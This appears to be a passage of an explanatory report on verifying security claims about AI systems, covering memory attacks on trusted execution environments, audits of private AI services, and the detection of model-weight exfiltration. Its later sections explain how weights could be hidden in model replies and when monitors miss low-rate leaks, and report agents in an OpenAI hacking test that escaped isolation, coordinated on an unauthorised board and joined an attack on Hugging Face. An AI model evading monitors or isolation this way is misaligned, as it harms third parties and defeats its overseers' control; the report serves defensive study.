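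TEE.fail extended this to DDR5, the memory in current servers, again for less than $1,000. Chuang and colleagues built the equipment from second-hand parts and say that a hobbyist could do the same. They extracted Intel's attestation credentials from a machine that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", its highest level of trust. They could then sign reports for SGX programs or TDX virtual machines that didn't exist. The Ritual engineer says the attack takes about 15 minutes and notes that one forged report passed verification even though its measurements were nonsense. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang's team extracted a program's signing keys from a protected virtual machine, despite a newer AMD feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. This broke secrecy, but the team did not report forging AMD's attestation.

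The attacks on Intel's chips also affect AI work that runs on GPUs. If the operator can forge the CPU's report, the verifier can't know whether the program that checks the GPU is genuine or even running. Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU report from another computer as their own, and passed Nvidia's attestation while running work with no TEE protection. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that Nvidia's reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine. One of the two applications Chuang and colleagues attacked was a front end for a language model. A user of such a service could see every check succeed and still be sending prompts to an unprotected server.

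*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that works on DDR5 servers with Intel TDX, Intel's server version of SGX or AMD SEV-SNP. The parts cost $159, excluding labour and development. The attacker has to control the server's software and visit the machine once, for a few minutes, to install an interposer. The rest of the attack happens in software.

On TDX, the team read the private memory of another virtual machine. They also made their own virtual machine present a trusted one's launch measurement, and the hardware issued a valid report with the false value. TDX has an optional mode, called cryptographic integrity, that protects memory more strongly. It stops attackers from interfering with other people's virtual machines, but they can still forge the measurements of their own. This forgery is the attack that matters for negative claims, because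 a dishonest prover wants to misrepresent its own software.

DDRop is also harder to notice than its predecessors because its small board runs at full speed. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that TEE.fail, an earlier attack, had to slow the memory down to suit its second-hand equipment.

| Physical attack | Cost of parts | Loss | Chips | Vendor's response |
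|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | About $50 | Secrecy and integrity on Intel; integrity and attestation on AMD | DDR4 servers with Intel SGX or AMD SEV-SNP | Out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Secrecy and truth of reports | Third-generation Intel Xeon with SGX | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Secrecy; truth of reports on Intel, and of Nvidia's GPU checks | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 | Out of scope, no fix planned |
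| DDRop (2026) | $159 | Integrity; secrecy and truth of reports on Intel TDX | DDR5 servers with TDX, server SGX or SEV-SNP | Told in advance; standing policy excludes physical attacks |

None of this shows that anyone has used such an attack outside a laboratory, and The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail that way. But a prover who forged its own reports would be attacking its own machine, so there would be no victim to notice the attack.

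### Diverted connections

A genuine report from a chip that nobody has tampered with can mislead a verifier whose connection ends at a different machine. The usual defence is to include a hash of the connection's key in the report, as in the auditor's checks described earlier. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, published in July 2026, suggests this defence is weaker than it appears.

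Sardar and colleagues studied attested TLS, which combines attestation with the protocol that secures ordinary web connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that they tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection. None prevented an attack in which the client verifies a legitimate server but then, without noticing, encrypts its data to a compromised one. One resulting flaw, CVE-2026-33697, received a high severity rating, and the affected products include the service that runs AI features for WhatsApp.

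The attack works because attestation is designed to identify a server's software, not its location. A client that wants one particular machine may therefore accept another, exposing its data to someone it never meant to trust. For the same reason, an auditor may successfully check one server and learn nothing about the server that answers her.

The finding also makes the physical attacks more useful, because an attacker who can divert connections to a compromised machine elsewhere doesn't need to reach a well-guarded server. The flaw is in the protocol, so chip makers cannot fix it with a processor update. A working group at the IETF, which sets internet standards, is writing a standard for attested connections with the help of formal verification, meaning mathematical proofs about the protocol's design.

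### Who counts as an attacker?

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the memory attacks work, but say they never promised that their products would stop them. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change Intel's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations, for the same reason, and cites AMD's technical paper setting out the threat model for SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives a similar answer to a report on physical memory attacks.

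Chuang and colleagues give an engineering reason for this position. The earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. The server designs use weaker encryption so that they can protect up to a terabyte. Without this change, TEEs would have been far too small for large language models.

Critics argue that excluding physical attacks defeats the purpose of the product. In *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a security specialist named Moore says that physical access is "the entire point". According to the article, more than a dozen organisations gave confusing, misleading or false assurances about what their TEEs protect against, and none of the chip makers states the exclusion prominently. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that vendors sell confidential computing as protection from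 the cloud provider, whose staff have physical access to the servers.

Both sides have a case because they have different users in mind. Chuang and colleagues point out that designers built server TEEs for data centres and left physical security to the operator, while many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. Excluding physical attacks may suit a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, but not an auditor checking a prover that owns the servers.

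Vendors partly choose which attacks to defend against. In December 2025 AMD released firmware updates for another attack that required physical access, even though the attack fell outside its threat model (AMD, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). AMD has also begun to add physical defences to some chips (Amir, 2026, *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*), but these appear to be its Versal chips and not the EPYC processors that run SEV-SNP.

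### Do guarded data centres solve the problem?

Defenders of TEEs say that attackers can't get near the machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. An intruder would have to smuggle in equipment, fit it to a live server and come back with the data, and several people would probably know. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025 and thinks designers should not try to remove the host from the trust boundary. On this view, the technology makes it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data, and no cloud company would order staff to steal from customers because one whistleblower could ruin the business.

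This is a good answer when the prover is a tenant. If a small AI company rents servers from Google, Google's guards keep that company's employees away from the racks, and an auditor can treat Google as an independent custodian. The answer fails when the prover owns the building, because the guards then work for the prover.

It has gaps even for tenants. DDRop needs only one short visit and doesn't slow the memory, so fewer people need to know than with earlier equipment. Someone could also fit an interposer before the server arrives. SecurityWeek's report on Battering RAM lists tampering during manufacture or shipping as a possible route, along with rogue employees and law enforcement. Governments may not need to touch the hardware. The Ritual engineer notes that the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These are demands for records, and the recipient may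 not tell the customer about them.

The auditor also has to know that the server is in the guarded building, which an ordinary report does not show. According to the essay, Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and anyone could run it on a TDX server in a basement and obtain a report that looks the same. A dishonest company could therefore claim Google's physical security without renting from Google. Microsoft's Azure adds a signature that ties the virtual machine to its cloud. Amazon's Nitro does too, but it does not encrypt memory and is not a TEE in the same sense, so it offers no defence against an Amazon insider with physical access.

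A reader of the essay objected that it seemed to conclude that TEEs don't work and that everyone should simply trust the big cloud companies. The author replied that current TEEs fail only when an attacker has physical possession of the machine, which a reliable custodian prevents. The author conceded that relying on such custodians concentrates trust in a few companies and does not solve the problem of government compulsion.

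### What patches and revoked keys can repair

Patches work well against flaws in firmware and in the processor's updatable instructions, such as the TDX module flaws, StackWarp and Fabricked. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* explains that its patching process, Trusted Computing Base Recovery, adds the latest signed components, which everyone concerned then has to install. Because a report includes version numbers, a verifier can see whether the operator has installed them. But the verifier has to enforce the update, and SGX.Fail showed how long vulnerable machines can go on passing as trusted.

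A patch also does not stop someone from using a key they have already stolen. The chip maker can revoke the key's certificate, but only if it knows which machine is affected. A victim that discovered the theft might tell the chip maker, but an operator that extracted its own key to forge reports would not.

The memory attacks are harder to fix. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that no processor update can change the memory encryption engine in current CPUs, and they expect attacks on the memory bus to remain practical for the foreseeable future. A lasting fix for Battering RAM would also require redesigning memory encryption. TEE.fail recommends rewriting software to leak less through encrypted memory, but this is likely to be expensive and would not restore trust in reports from a machine whose attestation key has already leaked. Servers on sale today will therefore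 stay vulnerable as long as they are in service.

The Milan flaw is just as permanent and needs no physical access, but it is easier to contain because it affects one ageing processor generation, which a verifier can exclude. Excluding every server with DDR5 memory would leave almost no servers to attest.

### Signed statements of where a chip is

If current hardware cannot resist attacks by someone with physical access, a verifier needs evidence of who has that access. Chuang and colleagues observe that several blockchain projects responded to TEE.fail by checking that a known cloud provider hosts the server. A stricter option is to accept only specific processors that someone has confirmed are in a secure place. The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail already restricted who could join or began to do so, and that none still accepted a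 valid attestation report as sufficient.

Intel has proposed a standard form for evidence of who controls a platform, called the Platform Ownership Endorsement. Each TDX report carries an identifier for the platform that produced it. The company running the server signs a statement that it controls the platform with that identifier, and the verifier checks the statement alongside the report. If the operator resets the platform's SGX keys, the identifier changes and the old endorsement stops working, which helps with recovery after a key theft. When the essay appeared, Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP.

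The endorsement helps most when the signer and the prover are different companies. A hosting company that signs for a tenant's server risks its own reputation and has little reason to help the tenant cheat. An AI company that signs for servers in its own data centre adds only another unsupported assurance. The signature identifies who is responsible if the assurance is false, but it doesn't show that nobody has opened the machine.

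Proof of Cloud, a joint effort by several blockchain projects, relies on human witnesses instead of the operator to verify that particular hardware is under a particular provider's control. It plans to record the results in a public append-only log. This suits negative claims better, because the witnesses can be independent of the prover. The design also includes a cryptographic check that ties a report to a provider's hardware, and a higher level with continuous monitoring. According to the essay, only the human witnesses were in operation, and the public log could not yet be searched. Checking processors one at a time does not scale to a cloud with hundreds of thousands of them, though it might be manageable for a regulator interested in a few hundred.

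A witness who inspects a server cannot vouch for what happens to it afterwards. With DDRop, a few minutes of unsupervised access to the machine would be enough to make the earlier inspection worthless. Until continuous monitoring exists, the verifier has to rely on locks, seals, cameras or repeat visits between inspections, and someone other than the prover has to control these safeguards.

Hardware that protects its keys even from its owner would remove much of this burden. The Trustless TEE Initiative aims to build such hardware from open designs. The chip would regenerate its signing keys from variations in its own silicon, and probing it would tend to destroy them. The signing component alone is a four-year programme, and the full processor still needs a feasibility study.

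## What do private AI services prove about who can read users' data?

Apple, Meta and Google each run an AI service that they say processes users' messages and requests on company servers without letting the company read them. An ordinary cloud service can only promise this. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced Apple's service in 2024, points out that outsiders generally cannot verify a promise not to log data. A software update or an engineer dealing with an outage might accidentally log it. End-to-end encryption, which protects messages between two people, does not solve the problem, because a server needs the unencrypted text to run a large model on it.

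Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages and suggests wording, and Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. All three isolate the data in hardware and use attestation, but differ in who can check the attestation.

### One request, from the phone to the server and back

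Meta describes its system step by step in *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026. Suppose a user asks for a summary of 40 unread messages.

The phone first obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without identifying the user. It then contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which removes the phone's internet address. Meta's systems choose a server without access to the user's identity.

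The server is a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor. It replies with an attestation report and signed proof that its measurement is in a log kept by Cloudflare. The report includes the phone's nonce and a hash of the connection's key. The WhatsApp app already holds AMD's root key, Cloudflare's public key and the minimum firmware versions it will accept. It checks the reply against these, and also checks that the software has not expired and that Meta has not withdrawn it. If any check fails, the app sends no messages.

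If the checks pass, the app opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the virtual machine and sends the 40 messages through it. This virtual machine passes them to another, which runs the language model on an Nvidia GPU. The phone checks only the first virtual machine before sending the messages and relies on the software there to check the others.

The servers are supposed to keep nothing after returning the summary, but attestation alone cannot show this. Meta says that the program that receives requests has no database access and never writes them to storage, and that the model server turns off a cache that could persist after a request ends. Each Apple server encrypts its data disk with random keys that it loses on every restart, so anything written there by accident then becomes unreadable.

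Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's commentary on Apple's design, noted that Apple can keep a promise to retain no user data only if the service just runs models. If Apple also used the system to train models, it would retain some of the data.

### Why the phone needs a public log

A phone cannot review and build the software as an expert auditor can, so someone has to tell it which measurements to accept. If the company only signed a list of approved measurements, it could also sign a version of the software that copies messages and run that version for a single user. An insider or a thief with the signing key can also validly sign a program that the company never meant to release. Google, explaining why it now logs releases of its Android apps, calls a signature a certificate of origin and a log entry a certificate of intent.

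A company that uses a public log can still approve a malicious version of its software, but it has to leave a permanent record of that version. Researchers can then ask for the program behind each entry and examine it. The phone accepts a version as soon as the log lists it, even if no outsider has examined it. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it. Meta may hold back a release that contains confidential security fixes, typically for up to 90 days. A user's data may therefore pass through software that outsiders cannot inspect until weeks later.

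The log's keeper also has to show everyone the same list. Cloudflare maintains Meta's log without the Merkle tree that would make hidden changes easier to detect, so users have to trust Cloudflare not to sign an entry and then conceal it. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), the Trail of Bits audit of the system, lists this reliance on one honest party as an informational finding, which Meta left unresolved.

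Even when researchers receive the program, it is in machine code, which is slow and difficult to analyse. Source code is much easier to read, but researchers need to know that it produced the program in the log. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file, so researchers can check that its hash matches the log entry and the attestation report. Outsiders cannot rebuild Meta's virtual machine images from public sources. Hess and colleagues rated this a high-severity problem, and Meta has only partly resolved it.

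### Stopping the operator from singling out one user

An operator that can break into one of its own servers, for example with the physical attacks described earlier, gains little if requests reach that server at random. It would gain far more by sending one journalist's requests there. All three companies therefore try to prevent their own staff from linking a request to a person.

The relay hides the user's internet address, and the anonymous credential replaces the user's login. Apple's credentials use a blind signature, which means Apple signs a token without seeing it. Apple can later recognise its signature but can't tell which signing it came from. Apple also has the phone encrypt each request for a small set of servers, which a load balancer chooses without knowing who sent the request. A single compromised server could then read only a small portion of requests.

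Hess and colleagues found three medium-severity flaws in Meta's version of these protections. Two arose because Meta's own servers gave each phone the public keys it used for credentials and for the relay. An insider could have given one person a different key, then used it to recognise that person's supposedly anonymous requests and send them to a compromised server. The third flaw let the credential server mark a user by returning a faulty token. Meta fixed all three, and Fastly now distributes the keys so that Meta cannot vary them from user to user.

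Meta left a weaker method open. Requests enter its network at about 100 locations, each serving a region, so an insider could narrow the search to one region and compare the timing of credential requests with that of queries. Meta replied that this would be difficult once the service had many users, and that it planned to make the timing less revealing.

The design has also changed since the Trail of Bits audit, when all requests went through Fastly. Meta now lets some features connect directly to the server once the system has chosen it, which may reveal the user's IP address to Meta. Protection then depends on random selection of servers, a minimum number to choose from and strict limits on retries.

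None of these measures works if the company and the relay cooperate. In their audit of Google's system, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025), Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues consider a court order the most likely cause of such cooperation. They also note that if only one person were using the service at a given time, Google could identify that person from timing alone.

### The WhatsApp audits

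Meta commissioned two security firms to examine the WhatsApp system. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 vulnerabilities in their reports, 21 from NCC Group and 28 from Trail of Bits. NCC Group (2025) worked mainly from source code and covered the message summaries. Six Trail of Bits consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on their review in February 2025, with full access to the code and deployed machines. They returned in April and May to check Meta's fixes.

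| Trail of Bits findings | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 |

Two of the high-severity flaws came from settings that the measurement left out. The virtual machine loaded a configuration file after the hardware took the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used that file to make the machine run extra code, such as a program that copied every message, and the attestation report would still have passed. Meta now checks the file strictly and rejects dangerous settings.

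The other flaw involved the tables that list the hardware for an operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables, but the measurement did not cover them, so a hostile hypervisor could have described fake devices and used them to read protected memory. Meta changed the start-up software so that altering the tables now changes the measurement. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits concludes that developers must either measure every piece of data a TEE loads or treat it as hostile, and expects other systems to have similar flaws.

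The checks themselves also had serious flaws. The app accepted the firmware version stated in the attestation report without comparing it with AMD's certificate, so compromised old firmware could have passed as new. The reports also contained no nonce, so someone who broke into a server once could have reused its report and keys indefinitely to run a false server anywhere. The machines that ran the language models did not verify the GPU's attestation.

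Meta fixed these too, and reports now include a nonce from the phone. Trail of Bits recommends a stronger link computed from the connection's whole opening exchange. Meta's October 2026 paper still describes the nonce and the hash of the key, although the diverted-connection flaw published in July affects the WhatsApp service.

Trail of Bits writes that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but the firm's audit lists two high-severity findings as only partly resolved. One is the lack of reproducible builds. The other is that nothing tied an attestation report to Meta's machines, so a key extracted from an AMD processor elsewhere could have helped an attacker impersonate them. Meta now records the identities of its authorised machines in the outside log. Hess and colleagues also recommended custody records for processors and tamper-evident protection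 for servers. The auditors did not test physical attacks, and their scope excluded specialised physical attacks on Meta's production machines.

Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could access user data while the servers processed it, or that the servers kept it afterwards. This supports Meta's claim for the system as it stood in early 2025. Meta has since begun updating the base software roughly weekly, and each release could introduce a new fault.

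### Google checks its own servers

Google's service gives outsiders less to check. NCC Group spent 100 person-days on the review that Anderson and colleagues describe. The review produced 11 findings, three rated medium risk, four low risk and four informational. Two of the medium-risk findings are flaws that could let an attacker exhaust a server's memory or other resources, and the third is the timing weakness. Google said it was working on the first two and that the number of users already made timing attacks difficult.

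The phone trusts a public key built into its software. Google's internal key store uses the matching private key only for servers approved by Borg Prime, the system that coordinates work across Google's network. Borg Prime approves a server only after checking its attestation report. The user therefore relies on Google to check its own servers.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that this gives strong protection against a rogue administrator but not against Google as a whole. The company could have Borg Prime approve a modified server that copied users' data. They consider this power unavoidable because Google designs the AI chips (TPUs) that process the requests, and because no practical method can run a modern model on encrypted data. These reasons explain why users must trust the hardware maker, but not why outsiders can't inspect the attestation evidence. Apple's and Meta's designs send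 such evidence to the user's device.

Google's documentation says that only three programs process raw user data. The auditors could examine how those three behave when they crash, but could not confirm that no other program received the data. For part of this work, they had no access to Google's systems and instead watched a demonstration over a shared screen.

Google's technical brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), states that Google publishes a hash of each server program before the program handles traffic. Google also promises in the brief that future releases will let experts inspect the attestation evidence. At the time of the audit, only Google and auditors it admitted could verify whether someone had compromised the system.

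### What a user can verify

The services differ most in how much of the software outsiders can see.

| Service | Who checks the attestation report | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | The user's device, against a public log | Program files for every production release, and some source code |
| Meta Private Processing | The WhatsApp app, against Cloudflare's log | Program files, for researchers Meta considers eligible; no models or system prompts |
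| Google Private AI Compute | Google's internal systems | Hashes of programs; more for auditors Google admits |

Tinfoil, a start-up that runs openly available models in TEEs, goes further than these three by publishing the source code of its server software and of the program that customers use to check it. In 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference that aims to protect the company's model as well as users' prompts. The design gives users no running service to check.

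If nobody has broken the hardware, an Apple or WhatsApp user's device has good evidence that its data went to software listed in the log. Researchers who can obtain that software can find out what it does. Users who can't inspect it themselves have to rely on those researchers and on auditors paid by the company.

Users also have to trust the app, because the company making the claim wrote the program that checks it. A dishonest version of WhatsApp could skip the checks or send messages elsewhere. Meta lets users export a record of their requests, including the attestation reports and log signatures, and an expert could verify those signatures independently. But the app produces the record, so a dishonest app could leave out data it had sent to another server.

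The evidence that the company cannot read users' data is stronger than the evidence that it can learn nothing about that data. Trail of Bits found that Meta's system did not hide the size of the model's output, and Meta left this low-severity finding unresolved. Anderson and colleagues found that an observer of Google's encrypted traffic could work out the length of requests and replies.

Apple has begun to separate the company that writes the software from the company that houses the machines. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026 that some requests would run on Google Cloud, using Intel TDX and Nvidia GPUs. Google's staff have physical access to those servers, but Apple controls the software and says it does not rely on confidential computing alone. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the machines and requires components that could leak user data to have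 attestation rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview, so the first users did not have all of them.

Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built open-source software for the same project's host machines so that outsiders can inspect it. Google's own service did not offer that much access when it launched in November 2025.

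Some data leaves these systems by design. When a WhatsApp user asks about recent news, the model may write a web search based on the request and the conversation. The server sends this query unencrypted to Meta, which forwards it to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each request to five queries, and does not attach the user's identity. Users can see the queries and turn the feature off. But each request can therefore send Meta up to 500 characters drawn from a private conversation, and outsiders cannot inspect the model or the system prompts that determine what the queries contain. The same white paper says that features built on Private Processing share no data with anyone else, which is not true of web search.

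## Can an operator prove that no data left a closed system?

The private AI services let some data out on purpose, because the user needs a reply. Other systems are supposed to be closed, so that data can leave only through a few known exits or not at all. AI developers make this claim about the servers that hold their model weights (the billions of numbers a model learns in training) and about the sealed environments where they test whether new models can carry out cyberattacks. Computer scientists have worked on such claims since the early 1970s, and one of the first papers suggested settling for a limit on how much data could leak.

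### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else wrote. The customer can stop the program from reading any other files, but the program might still send its owner the data it was given. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. He noted that a customer can use wrong results as evidence against the owner, while a leak generally leaves no sign that it happened.

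The program can leak data in obvious ways, such as saving it in its owner's directory or sending the owner a message. It can also hide data in something it is supposed to produce. If the owner receives a copy of the customer's bill, the program can encode data in the amount. A bill for any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024 can carry ten bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. The program can also alternate between heavy and light work, so that another program on the same computer can detect the changes in speed. Lampson called this a covert channel, because nobody intended the computer's speed to carry information. He pointed out that any effect on the system, however small, is enough. With a suitable encoding, the data gets through reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

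Even a slow channel can leak an important secret. Suppose a closed system sends one reply a minute, and a compromised program inside it chooses whether each reply goes out in the first or second half of the minute. The text of the replies may be harmless, but the timing of each one carries one bit, so a 256-bit encryption key leaks in 4 hours and 16 minutes. The operator can close this channel by holding every reply until the end of its minute, which slows the service. The operator then has to consider the length of the replies, their order and the power the machine draws, which can also carry data. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

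Lampson's "A Note on the Confinement Problem" (1973) considers a rule of total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program, and rejects it as impractical. Even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. The paper instead proposes letting the customer determine in advance what information the program sends through the bill and through covert channels. The operating system would enforce this, for example by slowing the program down. Because enforcement might require substantial computing resources, a customer willing to accept some leakage could instead limit the covert channels' capacity.

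An operator that follows this suggestion claims that at most a certain number of bits could have left through the exits it examined. An auditor can check the number by multiplying each exit's capacity by the time it was open. This is much easier than showing that nobody learned anything, which no log of a single run can establish. The limit holds whatever the messages meant and however cleverly someone encoded them, but it does not cover any exit the operator did not examine.

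### Limits on outgoing traffic

A cap on outgoing network traffic is one way to impose such a limit, and it suits model weights because they are so large. In May 2025, Anthropic listed egress bandwidth controls among the measures it had introduced to protect weights from non-state attackers. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) says the controls were meant to prevent theft of the entire set of weights. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected.

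The protection a bandwidth limit gives depends on the size of the secret. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte would take about 12 days to leave the system.

| Secret | Size | Time to leave at 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.03 milliseconds |
| Contract | 100 kilobytes | 0.1 seconds |
| Customer database | 1 gigabyte | About 17 minutes |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | About 11.6 days |

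The operator would have to cut the limit to one bit every 65 minutes to make sending the key take as long as sending the weights, and no useful service could run at that rate. A traffic cap can therefore be good evidence that nobody copied a large model over the network, but it is almost no evidence that no customer's document left.

The cap also has to apply to the whole facility. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server may send one megabyte per second, the attacker can send out the full terabyte in 100 seconds.

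A meter that records the total data sent can support a claim about past transfers. If 300 gigabytes have left since the operator installed a one-terabyte model, a full copy cannot have left through that exit. But a copy stored at a quarter of the numerical precision would need only 250 gigabytes, so the auditor should compare the total with the smallest version a thief would want. She also needs to know that the meter's readings are accurate and that there is no other exit, since someone could carry the weights out on a disk. The operator's own meter is not independent evidence, because the operator could falsify its readings. A later section covers devices that would record all of a data centre's traffic for an outside inspector.

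RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels for model weights in 2024. As Rinberg and colleagues summarise it, a level 3 system can likely stop cybercrime groups and insiders, a level 4 system can likely stop most standard operations by the most capable cyber organisations, and a level 5 system could plausibly stop most of those organisations' top-priority operations. Rinberg and colleagues aim to help systems move from level 3 to level 4 by making a secret theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

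### Hidden data in a model's replies

A public AI service cannot set a very low cap on outgoing data, because its replies to customers often total hundreds of gigabytes a day. An attacker who controls the server could break the weights into pieces and hide them in those replies, a technique called steganography. Filters that look for strange text are little help, because the hidden data can sit in ordinary sentences. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem implying that, if basic cryptography works, some hiding scheme can fool any practical test of the messages. They therefore try to reduce how much data the replies can hide.

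The method relies on how a language model generates text. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat these choices and should get nearly the same reply. An attacker who wants to hide data in the reply has to change some of its tokens.

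In the proposed system, a gateway between the model's server and the outside world logs every prompt, reply and seed. A separate verification server takes a random sample from the log and checks it with a trusted copy of the model. It feeds each whole prompt and reply into the model, which produces the probabilities for every position in a single pass. This uses the hardware several times more efficiently than generating the reply again. The security team then investigates large discrepancies.

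Honest servers do not always produce the same tokens. Computers round numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order in which a GPU adds them depends on how busy it is. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one the server picks. In the experiments, this could happen at about 2% of positions. The verifier therefore accepts every token that an honest server could plausibly have picked.

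If the verifier would accept *n* tokens at some position, an attacker can convey at most log₂(*n*) bits there without being detected. One acceptable token allows no bits, and two allow one bit. Suppose the verifier would accept two tokens at ten positions in a 500-token reply and only one at every other position. The reply can then hide at most ten bits. An attacker free to choose any token from a vocabulary of 131,072 could convey 17 bits at each position, or 8,500 in all. The log₂(*n*) limit holds for any encoding, so the defender does not have to guess which one the attacker uses.

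Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four openly available Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They used 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and limited replies to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the checks cut the information an attacker could send undetected to less than 0.5%, which makes a theft at least 200 times slower. The minimum time to steal a one-terabyte model through a service that sends about a terabyte a day rises from about a day to more than 200 days. The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 1% in its abstract but as 0.01% in its introduction.

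The verification server can check only a sample of messages because a large theft needs many of them. If 1% of messages hide data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one that does. For a 99% chance of including at least 100, the server has to check 12,460 messages.

The method relies on demanding assumptions. The log has to contain every message exactly as it was sent, and nobody may have tampered with the verification server. The attacker must not be able to choose the random numbers or predict which messages the server will check. The method limits only how much data can leave through the messages, so Rinberg and colleagues also assume that there are no timing or other covert channels and that nobody steals the hardware. An attacker might also find prompts that produce more near-ties than the ones they tested, which would raise the limit.

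The design protects a company from an attacker inside its own server. If an auditor used it to check the company, the company would control the log, the seeds and the verification server, and could make them match. Someone independent would have to hold all three. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the verification server in a TEE, but an operator with physical access to it could use the attacks described earlier.

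Turning the scores into a reliable alarm is also difficult. Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine the evidence from many replies. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token the checks rate as dangerous. Against an attacker who did not know the seeds, this rule missed every attack on all four models tested and raised an alarm on all the honest traffic. This happened because the attacker used only likely tokens, while rounding on honest servers occasionally produced an unlikely one. Warr, who works at Anthropic, is a co-author of both papers.

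The paper's own method first measures how often honest replies contain mismatches that rounding can hardly explain. It then keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises when new replies contain more of these mismatches than usual, and falls when they don't. A score of 200 triggers an alarm. If future traffic resembles the traffic used for calibration, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%, however long monitoring lasts. The method caught every attack in which the attacker lacked the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms.

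An attacker who knew the seeds did better by deviating only at near-ties. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attack that sent 0.03 bits per token went undetected through all 250 replies. At that rate, sending a terabyte of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens, but sending a 32-byte key would take only about 8,400, far fewer than the 250 replies contained. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not protect small secrets.

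### Claims of isolation in 2026

All these limits assume that the operator knows every route by which data could leave the system. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that systems they had considered isolated were not.

In July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills, and the agents were meant to be fully isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that agents were using such boards during training as early as May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed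 to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. If OpenAI had certified in June that its agents were isolated, the certificate would have been false, and the company's own systems already held evidence of this.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing events. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of it. An auditor can use the same test on any two records of the same events,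 provided that whatever removed entries from one did not also remove them from the other.

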